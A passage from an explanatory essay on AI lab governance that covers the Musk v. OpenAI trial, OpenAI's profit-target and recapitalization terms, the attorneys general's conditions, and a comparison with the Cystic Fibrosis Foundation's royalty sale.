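Responsibility for past products can be just as hard to assign, as in the case of Character.AI. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI and Google over his conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. He had died before the license deal, but she argued that Google had helped create the technology. A federal judge let the claims against both companies go forward in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. No court decided how much responsibility a company takes on when it licenses a chatbot's technology and hires the people who made it.

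Ownership safeguards such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the same gap, because they determine who can elect the directors but can't make researchers stay. A license is easier to control because the lab has to sign it. Inflection was in a reasonably strong position before the deal, since Microsoft wanted both the license and the waiver before it made any job offers. Inflection could have asked Microsoft to keep certain safeguards in any product built on its technology, and to let someone outside Microsoft check that they were kept. Those terms would not have covered what the team went on to build at Microsoft.

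## Did licensing pay for OpenAI's mission or displace it?

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had kept the mission while its staff and technology went to the for-profit arm, which licensed the technology to Microsoft. The split they described was much like the one at Inflection. OpenAI and Microsoft answered that donations could never have paid for the mission, and that the partnership had made the nonprofit extraordinarily rich.

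### What Musk's lawyers argued

Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, told the jury that Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit like a "shell" since 2019 and moved its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He argued that after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, OpenAI gave up its commitments to open source and safety and "enriched investors and insiders". The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialize OpenAI's intellectual property, Luciano-Adams reported, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. Molo compared the result to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal.

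The nonprofit's record helped Musk's case. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged knowing of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology from it. Nadella runs a different company and may have missed something. But Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Molo also told the jury the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had hired employees only a month before the trial and that its main work had become making grants. OpenAI's early donors were funding a research lab, though grants can also do a lot of good.

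In a 2018 email, Scott, a Microsoft executive, doubted that donors had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back", according to GeekWire. The email mattered because Musk accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI to break its promises. But Scott was guessing what the donors wanted, and the email doesn't show that he knew of any binding condition. Microsoft's witnesses testified that the company had carefully investigated OpenAI before investing and found no agreement with Musk that set such a condition, according to Local News Matters (2026), a California news site.

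Molo also pressed Brockman on why he hadn't given the nonprofit $29 billion of his OpenAI stake, which is worth about $30 billion. Brockman replied that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company since Musk left, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Whether insiders' gains came at the mission's expense depends on whether the nonprofit could have kept more of the company and still attracted the people who built it.

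### The defense

OpenAI's lawyers said some charitable missions need more money than donors will give. William Savitt, who led the defense, called AI a "textbook example" in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Musk had pledged $1 billion, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), but gave about $38 million. Brockman testified that the nonprofit had received less than $150 million from all donors, so Microsoft's first investment alone was nearly seven times as large.

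Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing". This is too strong for OpenAI's early years, when Amazon supplied it with cheap computing, and other investors put in a little over $100 million in 2019. His claim is more convincing for investments of a billion dollars or more. But even if OpenAI had no other source for that much money, the nonprofit might still have obtained a narrower license or a larger share of the profits.

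The defense also called experts to show that OpenAI's structure was normal. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He pointed out that a subsidiary can be much larger than its parent, citing a trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey candy company. But that trust still runs the school, while OpenAI's nonprofit moved its research, which was its reason for existing, into the business.

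Hemel's better answer to the gift-shop comparison was his testimony that most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. A museum that can replace its gift shop's managers can still protect its paintings. But OpenAI's nonprofit used this power once, in November 2023, and reversed the decision within five days.

Another defense expert, the accountant Louis Dudney, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. Musk's complaint was mainly about what OpenAI later did with the technology and reputation his money had helped to build. Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, argued that his gifts came with no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

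### The verdict

A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached such a trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. He asked for up to $134 billion for the nonprofit, not for himself. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit conversion undone.

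In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the claim to trial although she thought the evidence was unclear, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) had also argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had not made the cash donations himself. Much of the money had come through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a separate charity that legally owns the money once the donor has paid it in.

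On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether a charitable trust had existed or whether OpenAI had breached it.

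Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". But Eddy told The American Lawyer that the evidence on the deadline largely overlapped with the evidence on the claims themselves. Musk had known for years that OpenAI would need billions of dollars, and had pushed for a for-profit version under his own control. If so, the other founders are less likely to have deceived him about where the lab was heading. They may still have broken a promise that he waited too long to complain about.

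The deadline also limits what one can conclude from the verdict. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so a three-year limit reaches back to August 2021. By then OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, but the $10 billion investment and the 2025 restructuring came later. The jurors evidently thought Musk already had enough reason to sue by that date, and they did not decide whether the later deals were fair to the nonprofit.

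Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By May 22 he had asked for permission to appeal before the trial court finished with his remaining antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, and OpenAI had opposed the request. An appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the deadline was a factual question, according to Fortune (2026).

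### What the 2023 agreement promised the nonprofit

The trial also revealed how Microsoft, other investors and the nonprofit planned to divide OpenAI's profits. Under the 2023 terms, each had a "target redemption amount", the most it could receive for what it had put in. Microsoft's was $92 billion, the figure in the January 2023 board memo, which Nadella confirmed in court. The total and the nonprofit's target come from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk.

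| Holder | Contribution | Target | Multiple | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7.1 | 33.5% |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Technology valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 | 2.2% |
| Everyone else | Not reported | $176.9 billion | Unknown | 64.3% |
| Total | | $275 billion | | 100% |

Microsoft's target was 15 times the nonprofit's. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been that much more important. If it had, he said, "maybe they should have just done this without the nonprofit".

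For each dollar of value contributed, though, the nonprofit had much better terms than Microsoft. Its multiple of 100 was the one OpenAI gave its first investors in 2019, so the companies seem to have treated the technology as an investment in that round. The weak point was the technology's valuation of $60.8 million, less than half of the cash that donors had given the nonprofit. At the same multiple, a valuation of $920 million would have given the nonprofit a target equal to Microsoft's. The technology was hard to value in 2019 because OpenAI had no product and GPT-3 did not exist yet. But the $60.8 million also left out the nonprofit's name, its staff and its right to decide what the lab did next.

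John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, rejected Schizer's view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. He said some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them. The 2.2% share is misleading by itself, because the nonprofit was also entitled to whatever remained once everyone had received their targets. It would therefore get very little from a moderate success and most of the money from an enormous one.

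The investors' targets were also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI paid them. At that rate, Microsoft's $92 billion would become about $191 billion after four increases, since 1.2<sup>4</sup> is 2.07. If all the targets grew this way, the total would rise from $275 billion to $570 billion. Every extra dollar for investors would come out of what was left for the nonprofit. The investors' share would have risen unless OpenAI's value grew by at least 20% a year.

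### The October 2025 recapitalization

The recapitalization replaced these targets with ordinary shares and removed the cap on returns. Microsoft got about 27% of the new public benefit corporation, the nonprofit got 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

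The table gives a simplified calculation of what the nonprofit gave up. It assumes that OpenAI pays out its whole value at once, that no new investors joined after 2023, and that holders share any shortfall in proportion to their targets.

| Amount paid out | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 targets | The same after four 20% increases | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
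| $852 billion | $583 billion | $294 billion | $222 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,731 billion | $1,442 billion | $520 billion |

Before any increases, the nonprofit does better with shares than with the old terms only if OpenAI is worth less than about $363 billion. The table makes the old terms look better than they would have been, because later investors would have wanted their own targets paid before the nonprofit received the remainder. Many of them might also have refused to invest. SoftBank's funding depended on the conversion, and investors may have valued OpenAI at $852 billion only because their returns were no longer capped.

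Even so, the exchange changed what the nonprofit stood to gain. OpenAI had created the cap in case AGI made its owners richer than any investors in history, and the old terms would then have given the nonprofit most of the wealth. Now it would get about a quarter, plus whatever the warrant brings. In return, it has a valuable stake if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company. Microsoft gained most in the outcomes where OpenAI is worth the most. At the $852 billion valuation, 27% of the shares would be worth $230 billion, two and a half times Microsoft's original target.

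Testimony at the trial put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. That is a little less than 26% of $852 billion, probably because new investors had diluted the stake. At that value, it would be worth more than a thousand times what donors gave. Molo told the jury that this was no defense, because a bank robber who takes $1 million can't excuse the theft by pointing to the $100 million left in the vault. His comparison assumes that the money was already in the bank, but most of OpenAI's value came later, from work that Microsoft and other investors paid for.

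The nonprofit had at least one other offer. In February 2025, a group led by Musk's company xAI bid $97.4 billion for all its assets, including its control of the business. The board rejected the bid. The offer wasn't a neutral valuation, because it came from a competitor who was also suing OpenAI, but it made it hard to claim that the nonprofit's position was worth only a few billion dollars.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both had power to challenge the recapitalization because they oversee charities. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Their conditions included the following:

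- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the head of its safety committee, must not sit on the corporation's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

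The conditions also give the two attorneys general a written agreement to enforce, and neither official faces the doubts about standing that Musk faced as a donor. In April 2025, Bonta had declined to join Musk's suit.

The conditions are weakest where the same people serve on both boards. In May 2026, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the corporation, according to Luciano-Adams. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, asked reporters, "is the nonprofit really controlling what the for-profit does?" Directors who sit on both boards can easily carry out the nonprofit's wishes in the corporation, but they may find it hard to remove managers whose plans they have approved.

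### Did the license spare OpenAI from building products?

In 2019, Brockman predicted that licensing would let OpenAI avoid the distraction of a product. He was wrong within a year, since OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 before it announced the first license to Microsoft. It released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

One could argue in the plan's defense that license fees were never large enough to replace sales, so OpenAI never found out whether higher fees would have let its researchers ignore customers. ChatGPT's success was also partly an accident, since OpenAI released it as a free "research preview" and did not expect anything like the response it got. But by then its employees were already working toward the $100 million revenue target.

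Building products may have been consistent with OpenAI's mission. The Charter commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone, and a free chatbot lets far more people benefit from AI than a research paper does. Nadella argued this in court, saying the partnership had given millions of people access to AI tools. Brockman's concern in 2019 was narrower. He had thought that a product would change the lab's focus, and it clearly did.

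### How a funder shapes an organization

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed resource dependence theory. Organizations don't produce everything they need, so they have to satisfy the outsiders who supply the rest. A supplier has more influence if its resource is essential, if it can freely decide who gets the resource, and if the organization has few other sources. It has less influence if it also needs something from the organization.

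OpenAI from 2019 to 2023 fits this description closely. It needed computing power to train models, Microsoft was its only permitted supplier of large amounts, and Microsoft could make or refuse each new investment. The theory predicts that OpenAI would gradually come to want what Microsoft wanted, often without being ordered to. OpenAI's growing attention to revenue and business customers is consistent with that, as is its treatment of the nonprofit after Altman's return. Investors told Altman that they never again wanted the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI's leaders came to see the conversion as essential for attracting more investment.

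Microsoft may have sped up OpenAI's move toward business without causing it. Musk suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, and by 2017 the founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit arm. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company four months before Microsoft invested.

OpenAI has depended less on Microsoft since 2025. It has other suppliers and investors, and it has gone against Microsoft's interests by working with Amazon. As its dependence weakened, OpenAI removed the cap on returns, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in 2026 that it had filed for an initial public offering. If Microsoft had been holding it back from its original purpose, one might have expected it to move some way back toward nonprofit research. A defender of the theory could argue that OpenAI now depends on customers and the stock market instead, which is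 probably true, but it means the pressure came more from the cost of computing than from the license. Anthropic also sells products as fast as it can, though it never had a charity's structure or an exclusive licensee.

The theory also largely leaves out insiders' personal interests. OpenAI's employees owned about a quarter of the company by 2026. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, testified for OpenAI that its leaders were dedicated to the mission, but admitted on cross-examination that he had held shares worth more than $10 million. He may well believe what he said, but people with that much at stake have their own reasons to want the company to be valuable, whatever its funders demand.

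Better evidence that OpenAI's mission still guides it would be a decision that cost it a lot of money, such as holding back a profitable model for a long time on safety grounds despite investors' objections. The closest case on record is the board's firing of Altman, which was soon reversed.

### A charity that sold its royalties

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, also made a fortune from technology a company developed. Around 2000 it began paying a biotechnology firm, which Vertex Pharmaceuticals soon bought, to look for drugs that correct the defect underlying the disease. The foundation eventually put in about $150 million, roughly what OpenAI's nonprofit received from its donors. Vertex owned the drugs, and the foundation had a right to royalties on their sales.

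The first drug, Kalydeco, won US approval in 2012. In November 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights to an investment company, Royalty Pharma, for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had spent and about 20 times its 2013 budget. It used the money for more research, including for patients whose mutations the early drugs could not treat, and for their care. In 2020 it sold a remaining interest for another $575 million in cash.

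The deal also had critics, because Kalydeco cost about $300,000 a year per patient and the foundation, a charity for those patients, stood to earn more if Vertex charged more. The foundation had no say over the price, and its mission commitments did not bind Vertex, just as OpenAI's do not bind Microsoft.

But the foundation was the funder, so it never depended on Vertex for the means to do its own work. Vertex's scientists never worked for the foundation. After the sale, the foundation could spend the cash on a competitor's drug if that drug looked better. Drug research also needed far less money than frontier AI. OpenAI's nonprofit could not have paid for GPT-4 with $150 million and then waited for royalties.

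The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is much larger but consists almost entirely of shares in the company it is supposed to oversee. If its safety committee blocked a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could otherwise have given away. Its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on how many shares it owns, so after a public offering it could sell a large part of its stake and keep control, which would reduce its losses if it later blocked a model.
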